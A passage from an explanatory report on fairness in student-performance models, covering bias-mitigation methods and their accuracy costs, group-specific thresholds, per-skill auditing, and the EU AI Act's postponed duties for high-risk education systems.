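The gains are probably smaller than they look. Cock and colleagues tried several ways of copying students' records and reported the one with the smallest average gaps by gender and by school or country, which exaggerates the improvement. This choice also means the method needed demographic data after all. The samples were also small. If women in linear algebra failed as often as men, only about 28 of them needed help, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.13.

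The approach still has a practical advantage over adversarial training. Developers could use it without demographic data because it targets gaps in the model's training data rather than information about gender. Without demographic data, however, they could not tell whether it had helped girls or boys.

### When a fairer score comes from a worse model

In *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, Stinar and Bosch tested four methods of reducing unfairness, using a database of Texas school tests that covered more than five million students. They applied each method to three types of model that predicted which students would pass. The fairness measures improved by 22% on average.

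The original models were already weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.62. After the repairs, AUCs ranged from 0.38 to 0.53, and seven of the twelve repaired models ranked students worse than guessing. An average fairness score would not have shown this loss of accuracy. A school that used the repaired models to assign extra lessons would miss many of the students who needed help. The original models had little accuracy to lose, so the result may not apply to a good knowledge-tracing model.

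Some repairs also changed data or predictions in ways that students and teachers would find hard to accept. One altered the records so that nobody could infer a student's group from them, and in doing so moved some students from the group "Female" to the group "Asian". The database gave each student only one label, so gender and ethnicity appeared as alternatives. Two others changed predictions from pass to fail, or the reverse, to equalise error rates between groups. Stinar and Bosch call for attention to procedural fairness, which is whether a decision is made in a fair way, as well as to how its results differ between groups.

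### Different thresholds for girls and boys

A school can also leave the model unchanged and use a different cut-off for each gender. Hardt and colleagues proposed this as a way to satisfy equalised odds. Rzepka and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Kizilcec that used it so that a model missed the same share of each group. Dang and colleagues mention it as an option for knowledge tracing but did not test it.

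The method works well when the same score corresponds to different real risks for girls and boys. In the earlier example, a software fault halved every girl's predicted probability of failing, so a cut-off of 0.5 flagged three of the five boys and none of the girls. With a cut-off of 0.25 for girls, the tutor would also flag the three girls whose real risks match those of the flagged boys. A girl with a score of 0.30 would get help and a boy with 0.40 would not, which is right because her real risk is 0.60.

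The objection to using different cut-offs for different groups is that students with the same score can be treated differently. Baker and colleagues list a fairness constraint, called disparate treatment, under which a model may not decide differently about two students who differ only in their demographic group. The objection is strongest when the scores are calibrated, so that students with the same score have the same risk.

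Suppose a calibrated model gives every student a failure risk of either 60% or 20%:

| | High risk (60%) | Low risk (20%) | Expected to fail | Caught with a cut-off of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 girls | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| 100 boys | 20 | 80 | 28 | 12 (43%) |

To reach 75% of the failing boys as well, the school must give extra lessons to nine more of them. The failing boys it has missed are all in the low-risk group, where one boy in five will fail, so it has to give lessons to 45 of the 80 boys in that group, perhaps chosen by lottery. Thirty-six of those 45 would have passed anyway, and girls with the same 20% risk get no extra lessons.

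Someone who cares most about finding struggling students of both genders may accept that, but someone who thinks places should go to those with the greatest need will not. The choice matters less if the school has the resources to lower the cut-off for everyone.

Separate mastery thresholds for girls and boys are easier to justify when an audit finds that the model is miscalibrated. If the model overrates girls' mastery, a higher threshold for girls would give them the practice they need. But correcting each student's estimate from her own answers would be better, because a higher threshold for all girls also holds back those whose mastery the model already estimates correctly.

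### Auditing by skill and after every change

Because no fix works reliably, Dang and colleagues recommend that developers audit each platform separately, check individual skills as well as the average, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

An auditor of a mathematics tutor could take the students the model gave a 70% to 80% chance of solving the next fractions problem and compare how often the girls and the boys solved it. This tests calibration, which ABROCA does not measure. Repeating the comparison for each skill would reveal whether the model's estimates are too low for boys on a topic with wordy problems, even if they are too low for girls on other topics and the average looks fair.

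The amount of data limits how detailed the audit can be. On a skill where about 75% of answers are right, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between girls' and boys' success rates takes roughly 1,200 girls and 1,200 boys with one answer each. Checking 200 skills also requires a correction for the number of tests. Small platforms will have to combine related skills or wait until they have several years of records.

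A change of model is easier to audit because the developer can run the old and new versions on the same students, which removes much of the noise from the comparison. Dang and colleagues could therefore detect that AKT's income ABROCA was just 0.005 higher than DKT's (95% confidence interval 0.0025 to 0.0068). Switching models can also create new gaps. The three simpler models were about equally accurate for pupils under 13 and those over 16, whereas AKT's AUC was 1.7 points higher for the younger group. The same comparison makes sense after a change to the mastery threshold or the exercises, since either can alter who gets practice even if the model stays the same.

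Dang and colleagues suggest responding to problems found in an audit by going back to the earlier model or having a person review mastery decisions for the affected group and skill. Auditors also need to track missing data. On Eedi, 71% of students have no recorded income status, so an audit of income disparities cannot include them.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act already bans most emotion recognition in schools, and it will also regulate many learner models as high-risk systems. One listed high-risk use is evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. A school tutoring system that estimates pupils' mastery and then chooses their exercises fits that description. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but it never exempts systems that profile individuals, which learner models usually do.

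Providers of such systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The data governance rules also require them to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. The Act does not specify a fairness measure or set a maximum gap between girls and boys. A provider could therefore use a weak test to meet the duty to look for bias, unless standards or regulators require more.

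These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products that fall under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

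Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay did not change the duties themselves. It also did not affect the duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers tutors built on language models. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

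The amendment also makes some audits easier. It extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters most for data that EU privacy law specially protects, such as ethnicity and health. Gender does not have this special protection, so providers face fewer legal obstacles when comparing girls with boys than when checking whether their model works equally well for girls from an ethnic minority.
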